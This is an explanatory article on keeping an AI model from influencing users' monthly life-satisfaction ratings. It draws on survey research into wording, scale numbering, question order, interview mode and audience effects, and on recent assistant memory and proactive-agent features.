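# Keeping an AI assistant out of its users' periodic self-ratings: interface, wording, timing, blinding and custody

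## What an unassisted self-rating is and how an assistant can affect it

An unassisted self-rating is a person's rating of their own state, given without an AI assistant asking for, explaining, suggesting or recording it. For example, someone might talk to an assistant every day for a year about work, meals and family, and once a month rate their satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10. A researcher, a regulator or the company behind the assistant would like to read the twelve ratings as a record of how the person's year went.

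Whether anyone can read the ratings that way depends on the measurement channel, meaning everything a rating passes through: invitation, screen, question text, answer, storage and analysis. The assistant would be the easiest channel to use, because it is already open on the phone and the person already talks to it about their mood. But the ratings are partly meant to measure the assistant's own effect on the person. If it asks the question, talks through the answer and keeps the score, a rise from 6 to 7 may mean that the person's life got better or that they have got used to telling a friendly listener that things are fine.

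### Rating a life and rating a chat

Many chatbots already invite users to rate a reply, usually with a thumb up or down. Such a rating concerns text the person has just read, and the company has an obvious reason to use it to improve the product. A life rating instead concerns how satisfied a person is with their life. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, publishes guidelines for official statistics on well-being. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) classes satisfaction with life as a "life evaluation", a reflective assessment, and distinguishes it from affect (how a person feels) and eudaimonia (roughly, a sense of meaning and of functioning well).

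Chat ratings and life ratings can move in opposite directions, so neither can substitute for the other. Someone who relies on an assistant during a lonely winter may give every conversation the top rating and their life a low one, while a contented person may find the same assistant useless. The risk of confusing the two ratings is greatest when the life question appears inside the chat. If "How satisfied are you?" appears below a finished conversation about a tax form, users will take it as a question about the help they received.

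Ratings of how capable a person feels, or how much they rely on the assistant, belong with life ratings because they describe the person. But a question about reliance also mentions the assistant, which probably gives the person more reason to avoid criticizing it or to flatter it.

### Four steps between the question and the number

In *The psychology of survey response*, Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) propose that people answer survey questions in four steps. The person works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant material, forms a judgement from it, and picks one of the available answers. People do not always follow this order, and some choose an answer before they have heard the whole question, so the steps are best treated as a list of places where an answer can go wrong.

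Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*, argued that earlier questions in a questionnaire can affect all four steps. An assistant's messages before a rating resemble earlier questions but are longer and tailored to the person.

The first step in answering a question is understanding it. According to Tourangeau and Rasinski, earlier questions can supply a framework for interpreting a later one, and they can also make part of an answer seem redundant. Suppose a person has spent twenty minutes telling the assistant about a bad week at work, and the assistant then asks how satisfied they are with life. They may take "life" to mean mainly work and answer 4. Or they may feel that they have already covered work, take the question to be about everything else, and answer 8. On a form from someone who had heard none of this, they might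 have written 6. (All three numbers are invented.) The two effects can move a rating in opposite directions, and which way is hard to predict, so an analyst cannot simply subtract a correction afterwards.

Recall is just as open to influence. People don't review their whole lives to answer a survey, and what comes to mind easily counts for more. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who told a chatbot about his separation only so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. He says the chatbot then attributed both his crowded schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce, and "wouldn't let go of it" when he objected. Nobody asked Del Rosario to rate his life, so the case doesn't show how large the effect would be. But if he had rated it right after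 one of those exchanges, he would very likely have started from the divorce, whatever else had happened that month.

A person needs a standard of comparison to judge how satisfied they are, and an assistant that holds a year of their conversations can supply one. If it tells a user during their October rating, "You sounded much lower in March," the remark may be accurate and kind, but it still makes October look good by comparison.

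The last step is choosing a number. The person thinks "not bad, tired", and the assistant offers, "Sounds like a 7?" Agreeing takes less effort than deciding, so the person may settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, concluded that the cognitive model is still useful but neglects motivational and social sources of error, and that work on satisficing and on surveys as conversations helps to fill that gap. Both sources of error matter a good deal when an assistant is at hand, because answering is a chore and somebody seems to be listening.

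### The routes of influence

Seen from the assistant's side, there are six ways in which it can come to affect the monthly number:

1. It asks the question or rewords it. OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) provides questions together with instructions on phrasing and response scales, so that official surveys can use them as they stand. A language model that composes each message afresh gives no such guarantee.
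2. It seems to be the audience. A person who believes that the assistant will read the answer may soften a low score, or exaggerate one in the hope of sympathy.
3. It helps with the answer, by explaining the question, recalling events or proposing a number.
4. It has just been talking to the person. The temporary effect of that conversation on the rating is called carry-over.
5. It has access to past scores. With last month's 4 on file, it may raise the subject, avoid it, or try to cheer the person up before the next rating is due.
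6. It changes the person. A year of daily conversation can alter skills, habits, friendships and the way people describe themselves, and those changes can last.

The audience route depends on whether people believe the assistant sees their answers, while access to past scores depends on where the data actually go. A company can therefore block one without blocking the other. If it stops sending scores to the assistant but keeps the question under the assistant's logo, people may still answer as if the assistant were reading. If it moves the question to a plain web page but quietly copies the scores back to the assistant, people will answer frankly and the assistant will still have their scores.

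A chatbot that kept nothing between conversations and wrote only in reply could make little use of past scores and could not choose when to talk. Both limits have been disappearing. Persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps between conversations, came to ChatGPT in 2024 as a list of saved facts. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that composes memory in the background from many conversations. Its announcement, *Dreaming*, gives the intended scale as hundreds of millions of users over several years. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and warns that the summary users can see may omit details. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the profile includes things the user never said but ChatGPT inferred.

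Anthropic, the maker of the rival assistant Claude, opened memory to free users on 2 March 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reported that by August memory was on by default for free and paid individual accounts. Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, but this exclusion may not cover a life-satisfaction score.

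Assistants have also begun to start conversations. Meta released its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Anthropic followed with a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026) reports that Duet takes over the memory of the user's Claude account, sends a short report every morning, checks connected apps every few hours and contacts the user when something seems to need attention. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* describes how OpenAI's Dots carry context from one channel to another and do background research in the user's apps when they have no task. The companies present these agents as help with errands and office work, but they matter for a monthly rating because the user no longer decides alone when the last contact before it takes place. A briefing at eight can come just before a survey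 at nine, and it may contain a false alarm. The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* notes that Anthropic acknowledges Duet can misjudge urgency.

Claude's Reflect feature, which Anthropic added in July 2026, comes close to putting the assistant in charge of self-assessment. It summarises up to twelve months of a person's use of Claude and asks about Claude's role in their life, for instance which task they would want to keep for themselves. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds 'Reflect' Feature to Claude for Tracking Your Usage* reports that Anthropic does not use the information for anything else. Reflect does not collect a score, but it lets the product select the evidence, frame it and ask the question. An unassisted rating has to avoid this arrangement.

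### An additive model

A simple sum helps to keep the influences apart:

observed rating = current state + wording effect + audience effect + carry-over + effect of repeated measurement + random error

or, for month *t*,

$$y_t = s_t + w_t + a_t + c_t + m_t + e_t$$

The current state, $s_t$, is the answer the person would give on average that month to a reference wording of the question, in private, with no recent conversation or earlier ratings to influence the answer. Every other term is a departure from that baseline. The reference wording doesn't have to be perfectly neutral (no wording is), as long as it stays the same.

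| Term | Where it comes from | Design choice that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Current state, $s_t$ | The person's life and how they now judge it | None: this is what the rating should capture |
| Wording effect, $w_t$ | Phrasing, scale, order of questions, any explanation | Fixed text that the assistant neither writes nor explains |
| Audience effect, $a_t$ | Who the person thinks will read the answer | A separate interface and an independent body in charge |
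| Carry-over, $c_t$ | The conversation just before the rating | A lag between the conversation and the rating |
| Effect of repeated measurement, $m_t$ | Having answered the same question before | Fewer ratings, and a comparison group that starts later |
| Random error, $e_t$ | Everything that varies without a pattern | More people or more ratings |

The sum expresses a problem that the psychologist Norbert Schwarz described for comparisons between age groups. In *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report, he warned that an observed difference can reflect a true difference, a difference in how people arrive at their answers, or an unknown mixture of both. No calculation on the ratings alone can separate these, because each rating is a single number that depends on six unknowns. The survey's designer has to make the unwanted terms small, hold them constant, or vary them deliberately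 so that a comparison shows their effects.

Holding a term constant is often enough, because the change over a year is $y_{12} - y_1$ and any term with the same value in both months drops out of it. In an invented example, the average state of a group of users rises from 6.0 to 6.2. The wording adds 0.3 in both months. The audience effect grows from 0.1 to 0.6 as people become attached to the assistant, carry-over grows from 0 to 0.2, and repetition lowers the last month's average by 0.1. The average rating therefore rises from 6.4 to 7.2, which is 0.6 more than the rise in the users' state. Most of that error comes from the growing audience effect, and none comes from the wording.

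More respondents would not remove an audience effect that they all share. If random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging 900 people's ratings reduces the standard error of the monthly average to 0.05 points, but a shared audience effect of half a point still shifts that average by half a point.

If the assistant asks the question, even the effect of the wording is unlikely to stay constant. Anthropic lists five new versions of Opus, one of its main models, between February and September 2026, and a rewritten memory system in July. For a person who always used the newest Opus, the model asking the question would have changed five times that year, and an analyst could easily mistake a change in how the model asks for a change in users' lives.

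Three of the six routes have no term of their own: access to past scores, help with the answer, and lasting change in the person. Access to past scores acts through existing terms, because it can affect how the assistant asks, the conversation just before the rating, or how the assistant treats the person all month. Blinding, or keeping the scores from the assistant, therefore acts on several terms at once. If the assistant helps with the answer by giving an explanation, that amounts to a new wording and fits under $w_t$. If it suggests a number, the suggestion can replace the person's judgement altogether. The result is then partly the assistant's estimate of the person, which no longer fits the sum. It is better to prevent such help, since there is no good way to correct for it.

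The model also adds the effects together, though they may not be additive. An audience probably affects a rating more after an intimate conversation than after one about a spreadsheet, and a person already at 10 can't go higher. The sum is useful for seeing what each precaution does, but not for calculating exact corrections.

### Lasting change stays in the rating

The assistant's lasting effects on the person have no separate term because they are part of $s_t$. If the assistant helped someone find a better job in May, their satisfaction may rise, and an accurate rating should rise with it. Unwelcome effects are part of $s_t$ too. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told the Journal that chatbots build a story about who a user is and repeat it to them as though it were fact, which can make people's existing stories about themselves seem more real. Someone who has heard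 for a year that they are an anxious person may come to believe it. They will still believe it when they fill in a paper form a week after their last conversation, so separating the rating from the assistant's channel will not remove the effect. Osler gives no figures to support her argument, and how often this happens is unknown.

Such a rating is not clearly wrong. A life evaluation is the person's own considered judgement, so if that judgement has changed, no other number is more accurate. A person may also come to call a 7 what they once called a 5, a change of internal standard known as response shift. But the rating alone is not enough to determine how much of the change the assistant caused. Estimating that requires a comparison with similar people who did not have the assistant, preferably with access assigned at random. Collecting ratings separately from the assistant matters for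 this comparison too. If users give their ratings to the assistant and everyone else fills in a form, the difference between the groups will include the audience effect and the carry-over, which are present only among the users.

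## A separate interface: where the question appears and who seems to ask it

A company can have the assistant ask the monthly question in chat, show it on a fixed card inside the chat window, put it on a settings page, move it to another app or a log on the phone, or have an outside organisation ask it. Each option separates the question further from the assistant than the one before, so the assistant can usually see and add less, and the person has less reason to think it is reading their answer.

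### From the chat window to an outside organisation

When the assistant asks the question in chat, it chooses the words, reads the answer and replies, so the person can hardly doubt that it read the answer.

Anthropic has interviewed its users this way. In December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to tell Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude prompted to conduct interviews, what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer had a set list of questions but adapted its follow-ups to each answer. Many people began by talking about productivity, then spoke of time with their families when asked what they hoped productivity would bring them. That is a good follow-up in an interview, but it would be a fault in a rating because two people with the same first thought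 could give different numbers depending on the follow-up they received.

One respondent in South Korea described losing a friend after confiding in Claude instead, and addressed the interviewer as "you", evidently believing the interviewer and the assistant were the same. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what people wanted from it, 81% said yes. Without a comparable group who answered on a plain form, we can't tell how much politeness affected that figure.

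Anthropic states in its help pages that during the December interviews Claude could draw on a user's earlier conversations if memory was on, but that the answers would not enter memory or personalise later chats. A user who had not read the help page would probably have assumed that Claude would remember the answers, which may have affected what they said.

A fixed card inside the chat window replaces improvised wording with the same sentence and the same eleven buttons for everyone, and the software can send the tap to a database without passing it to the model. But the assistant's last message may still be visible above the card, and the user can type a question about it in the box below. Few people could tell from the screen that the model receives only part of the window, so most will probably assume the assistant sees the score.

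A settings page hides the conversation, but people may still suspect that the assistant reads their answers, since settings are also where they tell it about themselves. The page can also show the assistant's writing beside the question. Claude's Reflect, for example, is in the settings, but its questions come with an AI-written summary. MacRumors reports that Reflect requires memory and leaves out incognito chats, files from connected tools and conversations that involve health tools. Suppose someone discusses their worst worries in incognito chats and their test results using a health tool. They will read a summary of their year that omits both, and then a question about Claude's place in their life.

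Reflect also gives examples of how the person works with Claude and suggests improvements. That is close to a performance review. Someone who had just read it might well use it to judge how capable they feel, though how much this would change their rating is a guess.

If the question appears in a separate app or a mood log on the phone, the assistant neither writes it nor receives the answer unless somebody connects the two. The person probably thinks of the log as a private diary, or as something the phone's maker might see. But connecting them is easy, and people do it for other reasons. A user who lets an assistant read health data to discuss their sleep may not realise that the permission also covers their mood entries.

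Even when the questions are on a separate form, the assistant's maker may still read the answers. Mental, a company with an AI therapist, surveyed its users in February and March 2026 through the survey website SurveyMonkey instead of having the AI therapist ask the questions. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* describes the survey as part of routine business operations, and its researchers linked the answers to records of each person's sessions.

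The most separate arrangement is a message from a university or a statistical office, with a link to that organisation's own form. This gives the person good reason to believe that someone other than the assistant will read the answer. The assistant may still learn that a rating is due if it has access to the inbox where the invitation arrives. This arrangement also reduces replies, because a message from an unfamiliar sender is easy to ignore or mistake for fraud.

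Chatbot research has already used part of this arrangement. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and MIT ran jointly. They recruited participants through CloudResearch, an outside panel, paid them $100, and measured loneliness and emotional dependence by questionnaire rather than through the chatbot. However, OpenAI still helped run the trial, and participants had explicitly consented to analysis of their individual data, so they knew that somebody would examine what they did.

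### Looking good and being helpful

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people will view favourably. Demand characteristics are cues that let people guess what a study is meant to find, and a person who notices them may try to help produce that result. Someone who suspects that a company wants to show that its assistant makes people happier may add a point to their life satisfaction rating, even if they don't care how the answer makes them look.

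Both pressures will mostly push ratings of life satisfaction up. They can conflict when the question is about reliance, because a person may understate how much they depend on the assistant in order to seem independent, or overstate it to please the company.

Researchers seldom know the true answers to their questions, so they find it hard to show that an audience makes answers less true. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates for potentially sensitive information that the researchers could check against records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form. People on the web reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than people who spoke to an interviewer. The automated voice system came in between. No human was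 listening to those answers, so an audience cannot be the only difference between a spoken question and a written one, which is a reason for caution about voice assistants.

Answers to questions about well-being often differ by survey mode, but studies can't show which answer is better because no record exists of how satisfied someone really is with their life. *Social desirability bias and mode effect*, an article from ICMA, an association of local-government managers, cites a Pew Research Center comparison in which satisfaction with family was 18 percentage points higher by telephone than on the web. Telephone respondents were also 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. That answer may be more comfortable to give aloud, even though it isn't a cheerful one.

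*Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) reviews several earlier comparisons. In one, Conti and Pudney found that members of a British panel reported higher job satisfaction to an interviewer than on a questionnaire they filled in themselves. The researchers described this as people wanting to "put on a good show for the visitor". In another, Lyons and colleagues sent about 200 people a health questionnaire by post and, ten days later, gave them either a clinic interview or a second questionnaire, assigned at random. People reported better health in the interviews.

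Dolan and Kavetsos found that people reported higher life satisfaction by telephone than face to face, the opposite of what we would expect if a nearby interviewer makes people sound happier. They used the United Kingdom's Annual Population Survey from April 2011 to March 2012 and kept only first interviews, about 17,700 by telephone and 59,100 in person, because people could choose the telephone for later ones. All four well-being questions used a scale from 0 to 10.

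| Question | Telephone average | Face-to-face average | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 7.80 | 7.30 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Worthwhile activities | 8.05 | 7.60 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Happiness yesterday | 7.68 | 7.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Anxiety yesterday | 2.92 | 3.22 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The adjustment matters because the interview mode was not random. Telephone interviews went to addresses whose phone numbers were easy to find, and the people there were on average almost ten years older and more often married. Age, marital status, work, education, disability, region and date together account for about half of the gap in life satisfaction. Differences that the survey did not record may account for some of the rest.

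Dolan and Kavetsos conclude that social desirability alone cannot explain the result. They suggest that people on the telephone may pay less attention, or may give ratings nearer the top of the scale when a question is hard to interpret and nobody is there to clarify it. About 22.5% of respondents without qualifications rated their life satisfaction at ten, against about 9% of those with degrees.

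Even the adjusted gap of 0.26 points is more than a quarter of the difference the same analysis associates with being unemployed rather than employed. If a company moved its question from a card to an email halfway through the year, its ratings could shift by that much with no change in anyone's life. Subtracting a fixed correction might not remove the shift, because the mode also affected which people appeared satisfied. More education went with higher life satisfaction in face-to-face interviews, but not in telephone interviews. It is much safer to choose one interface and keep it.

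### When the listener is a machine

All of these interviewers were human except the automated voice. People might be franker with an assistant because they don't expect software to gossip, and there is some evidence for this.

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with a health-screening interview. The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist and had each of them talk to an on-screen character that nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the character was fully automated, and told the others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied whether a person really was controlling it.

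After exclusions, 154 people remained, half of them in each group. Those who believed they were talking to a computer averaged 16.5 on a measure of fear of being judged, against 18.6 for those who believed a person was controlling it. On a measure of impression management, or trying to look good, the averages were 56.3 and 59.8. Whether a person or a computer was actually in control made no significant difference to either score. A company that hides scores from its assistant therefore also has to convince the people giving them that the scores are hidden.

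The conference paper's measures are questionnaires about how people felt and presented themselves, and they do not count what people disclosed. The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in USC Today, the university's news service, which described people in the experiment as more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was listening. The researchers also excluded people who did not believe what they had been told, so the result applies to those who did.

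The experiment gives little support for letting the assistant ask, because it compared two beliefs about the same talking character and included no plain form. Gratch and colleagues warn that virtual humans may bring out more impression management than a form would. They also cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients' socially desirable answers increased over time with a virtual human and decreased with a text-based system. Such an increase would be worrying in a year of monthly ratings.

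The people in the experiment had also never met the character before and had no reason to expect to meet it again. An assistant with persistent memory, by contrast, can remember what a user tells it, and it cannot honestly promise that no human will see the answers. According to Anthropic's help page, for instance, staff with a need to know can see interview answers, and the safety team can review an interview that the company's systems flag.

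### Evidence that the audience matters little

Some well-designed studies found no audience effect where one would expect it. Reese and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of demand characteristics and social desirability on clients' ratings*, randomly assigned 102 therapy clients at two sites to three groups, all of which rated the working relationship with their therapist after each of their first three sessions. One group filled in the scale in front of the therapist and discussed it at once, another filled it in alone and discussed it at the next session, and the third filled it in alone and the therapist never saw the result. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups and did not correlate with a measure of social desirability.

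This is some evidence against the view that politeness inflates ratings, because these clients were rating the therapist who was watching them. If the therapist's presence had no effect there, an assistant's presence may have little effect on a rating of life in general. However, the study was small. With about 34 clients in each group, a comparison of two groups at one session has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.7 standard deviations. That would be about 1.3 points on the British life-satisfaction question, several times the gaps in the table above. Three sessions also gave clients little time to become attached to a therapist, and much less contact than someone has with an assistant they talk to every day.

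The assistant's logo may matter less than its conversation. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001) tested whether human touches in a web survey bring back social desirability bias. With 3,047 respondents, they varied whether the pages showed a photograph of a researcher or only the study's logo, and how much personal feedback people received. They found little evidence that these touches bring the bias back. A photograph on a survey page is a weak substitute for an assistant that can mention the user's children by name, but the result suggests that replacing the logo on a card would achieve little by itself.

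Having someone ask the question can even improve the data. *An Experimental Evaluation of Popular Well-Being Measures* compared a paper questionnaire that people filled in alone with two kinds of personal interview, and the interviews had less measurement error. In the additive model, an interviewer may reduce the random error $e_t$ while adding an audience effect $a_t$. That is a bad trade when tracking a large group over a year, since more respondents would have reduced the random error anyway. It could be a good trade when following one patient, because the doctor has only a handful of ratings.

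### Chatbots against forms

The most relevant evidence comes from direct comparisons between a chatbot and a form. One such comparison tested HopeBot, a voice chatbot that uses a large language model to administer the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression screen scored from 0 to 27. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) reports on 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China who completed the PHQ-9 both with the chatbot and by themselves. The two scores were identical for 45% of them. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91. The later article *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* gives 0.92, with a median absolute difference of one point.

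These figures make it unlikely that a chatbot distorts most people's answers badly. They are much weaker evidence against a small shift that everyone shares, which is what would spoil a trend. Suppose, to invent an example, that true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and that everyone scores exactly one point lower with the chatbot. The variance between people is 25, and the constant shift adds a variance of only 1²/2 = 0.5 between the two methods. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is then

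$$\frac{25}{25 + 0.5} \approx 0.98$$

so agreement would look almost perfect although every score had moved. An absolute difference can't reveal such a shift either, because it leaves out the direction. And since each person answered the same nine questions twice, some of the agreement may simply be memory.

Of the 75 participants who compared the two versions, 71% said they trusted the chatbot, HopeBot, more, partly because of its supportive tone and its guidance in interpreting the questions. Those features are useful in screening, where a confusing question may cause someone who needs help to be missed, but an unassisted rating should exclude them. HopeBot was also new to its users, so the comparison is little evidence about an assistant they have known for months.

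On this evidence the audience effect on a life rating could be anything from negligible to half a point, and it may grow. A company does not have to guess from therapy clients and telephone polls, because it can run the experiment on its own users. It would recruit people who agree to monthly ratings and assign them at random to a fixed card in the chat window or to an outside organisation's form, with identical wording and the same time since their last conversation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points when ratings have a standard deviation of σ, each group needs about

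$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. With σ at 1.9, roughly the figure in the British survey, and δ at 0.2, that comes to about 1,400 in each group, which is very few for a product with millions of users. The company would also have to compare how many people reply in each group, since those who tap a card but ignore an email may differ from those who answer both.

Comparing the groups in a single month would show only whether the interface affects ratings at that time. Repeating the comparison with the same groups a year later would show whether the gap has grown. If ratings on the card averaged 0.1 points higher than those on the outside form in January and 0.5 points higher in December (both figures invented), they would have risen by 0.4 points more than ratings on the form, even though the two groups had the same year on average.

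## Fixed wording, scales and question order

Ratings from a card and an outside form can be compared only if both groups answer the same question, and the same is true of ratings from January and December. Keeping the question the same means holding seven things constant, because a change in any of them can shift the ratings even when people's lives haven't changed.

| What to fix | A change that looks harmless | What it may do |
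|---|---|---|
| Item text | "Satisfied with your life" becomes "happy with how things are going" | Turns a judgement of a whole life into a report of mood |
| Response labels | The top label changes from "completely" to "very satisfied" | Makes a 10 easier to give |
| Number range | 0 to 10 becomes −5 to +5 | Changes the meaning of the low end |
| Order | A health question moves ahead of the life question | Gives health more weight |
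| Preamble | A new first line mentions the past year with the assistant | Narrows "life" to the part with the assistant in it |
| Recall period | "These days" becomes "today" | Lets one bad morning count for more |
| Translation | A translator picks a warmer word for "satisfied" | Moves one country's average and no other |

Translation is the hardest of these because there is no identical text to copy. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* used local partners and interpreters to find confusing wording at every site, then tried the questions on ten people. The survey itself always put the life question after the same earlier sections. A company can do this once for each language and then leave the text alone. If a model translated the question afresh every month, users would be answering untested wording.

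### What a friendly rewording changes

The English question in that study began "Considering all aspects, how satisfied are you with your life", and people answered from 0 to 10. An assistant that adapts its language to the user might instead write something like "Sounds like the new job is finally settling down! How are you feeling about things these days, 0 to 10?"

The second version is a different question, though most people would find it pleasanter to answer. "Feeling" refers to mood and "satisfied" to a considered judgement, which is the OECD's distinction between affect and life evaluation. "Things" is vaguer than "your life", and after a sentence about a job it probably means the job. The second version also drops "considering all aspects", which prompted the person to think beyond work. The cheerful opening makes a 4 slightly awkward to give, because it would contradict what the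 assistant has just said. Another user that month might get a sentence about her father's illness, and her 5 and the first user's 8 would then answer different questions.

The resulting error is probably systematic. A model that opens with whatever the user mentioned last will tend to open with good news in good months and bad news in bad ones, so its wording exaggerates the swings in the ratings. In the additive model, the wording effect $w_t$ then rises and falls with the current state $s_t$, often for many people at once, for example at Christmas. Even if the company stored every sentence its model wrote, it could not estimate the effect of the wording, because each version would have only one respondent.

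Official survey questions also have slants. Many surveys use the Cantril ladder, which asks people to imagine a ladder running from their worst possible life at the bottom to their best at the top, and to say which step they are on. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) bases the finding in its title on the words that 1,581 adults in the United Kingdom gave in response to the ladder. This slant does little harm to a yearly trend as long as everyone sees the ladder every time. But if a model chose the ladder in some months and a plain question using "satisfied" in others, part of the change between months would come from how much people were thinking about money and rank.

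### The numbers on the scale

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults face to face how successful they had been in life. They answered on an eleven-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The institute randomly gave some people a ladder numbered from 0 to 10 and others one numbered from −5 to +5. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of people with the 0 to 10 ladder chose the middle step or a lower one, against 13% of those with the −5 to +5 ladder. With both ladders recoded to run from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

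A difference of 0.9 points is large for a change that most designers would consider cosmetic. Schwarz and colleagues think that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" suggests a lack of notable successes when it sits next to a 0, but outright failure when it sits next to a −5. Someone who has done all right without achieving anything remarkable might therefore choose a low number on the scale that starts at 0 and a middling or positive one on the scale that starts at −5.

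People might also dislike giving themselves a negative number. To test this, 101 students filled in a questionnaire on their own, half rating their own success and half rating their parents'. Students' ratings of themselves averaged 5.96 on the 0 to 10 scale and 7.38 on the one with negative numbers, while ratings of parents averaged 7.04 and 8.13. The scale's effect on ratings of parents did not differ reliably from its effect on self-ratings, so this dislike is unlikely to be the main cause. In a third experiment, 22 students guessed how often a stranger had seen a doctor in the past month, given only his rating of his satisfaction with his health. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had ticked −4, and 1.0 if he had ticked 1 on the 0 to 10 scale, although both are the second-lowest step.

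Schwarz (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found the same pattern in ratings of politicians, both by mail and by telephone, so the numbers can affect answers even when people don't see them. The effect can also run the other way. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, analysed an experiment in which 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain rated the impact of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The −5 to +5 scale produced lower averages than the 0 to 10 scale, though the differences were only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. For the impact on people in the world, 82% chose a step below the middle of the −5 to +5 scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that the effect depends on the item, and that negative numbers may suit a subject people already see as bad.

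If they are right, nobody can publish a general conversion from one number range to another, so a team that changes the range of its life question has to measure the shift for that question.

### The question that comes before

A question asked just before the life question can also change what people think about when they answer it. In *Priming and communication*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked 360 undergraduates one question about dating and one about their life in general, and varied the order. For one comparison, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (quoted in the blog post *Grist for Arnold's Mill*) report that the correlation between students' happiness ratings and the number of dates they had had in the past month was close to zero when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

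A correlation like that could appear without any change in the average. Students with many dates may rate their lives higher than they otherwise would and students with few may rate them lower, leaving the mean unchanged even though the ratings now depend more on dating. An analyst who watched only the monthly average would miss this. Strack and his colleagues also found that when the two questions seemed to belong to one conversation, people treated dating as already covered and left it out of the general answer. The same could happen in a chat with an assistant, where nearly everything seems to belong to one conversation.

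Question order can also move an average, and the clearest evidence comes from Gallup, the American polling company. In January 2008 it began asking about 1,000 Americans a night to place themselves on the Cantril ladder. Because 2008 was an election year, it asked political questions first. From 6 January 2009 it asked only a random half of each night's sample the political questions. In a chapter on how Americans felt during the financial crisis, the economist Angus Deaton found that a question or two about politics lowered this half's average by about 0.6 of a step compared with the other half. In the same survey a year later, unemployed people averaged 0.8 of a step below people in full-time work.

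The effect was still present about sixteen questions later, when people who had been asked the political questions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. Later in the interview, they did not differ from people who hadn't been asked them in their reports of smiling and enjoyment the day before.

In April 2009 Gallup added a question in between, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life today, and the gap on the ladder fell below 0.1. The World Happiness Report (2013) recommends such transition questions but warns that they can have effects of their own, for example by making people think about family and relationships. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, call context effects "not easily removed". They found that a question about the direction of the country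 lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of it. African Americans rated their lives higher after a question about President Obama's performance. A transition question that restores the overall average may therefore still leave some groups' ratings too high and others' too low, which would make comparisons between those groups wrong.

### How large order effects usually are

Schwarz and Strack argued from experiments like these, in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), that people have no stable inner level of well-being to report and make up a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. If that were generally true, twelve monthly ratings would mostly record what people had been thinking about just before each one.

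Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The influence of chronically and temporarily accessible information on life satisfaction judgments*, disputed this. They pooled earlier order experiments in a meta-analysis, added studies of their own, and found that question order usually has a small effect. In their account, people judge their lives mainly by what is already on their minds, such as family, work or health, so a question about one of these adds little they would not have considered anyway. On this evidence, the dating experiment is an extreme case, and a designer has no reason to expect a correlation to jump from zero to 0.66 whenever two questions are swapped.

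The Gallup result is harder to dismiss, because it comes from a random split of about a thousand interviews a night over three months. Both findings can be right. Few people would consider politics when judging their own lives, so a question about it brings new things to mind, and in early 2009 most of them were unpleasant. When Gallup later cut the political questions to one, about approval of the president, Deaton could no longer detect a difference between the two halves.

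Questions about AI are probably more like questions about politics than questions about family. Many people have strong views on AI but would not think of it when judging their lives unless they had just been asked how much they depend on it. This is a guess, but putting the life question first has no downside.

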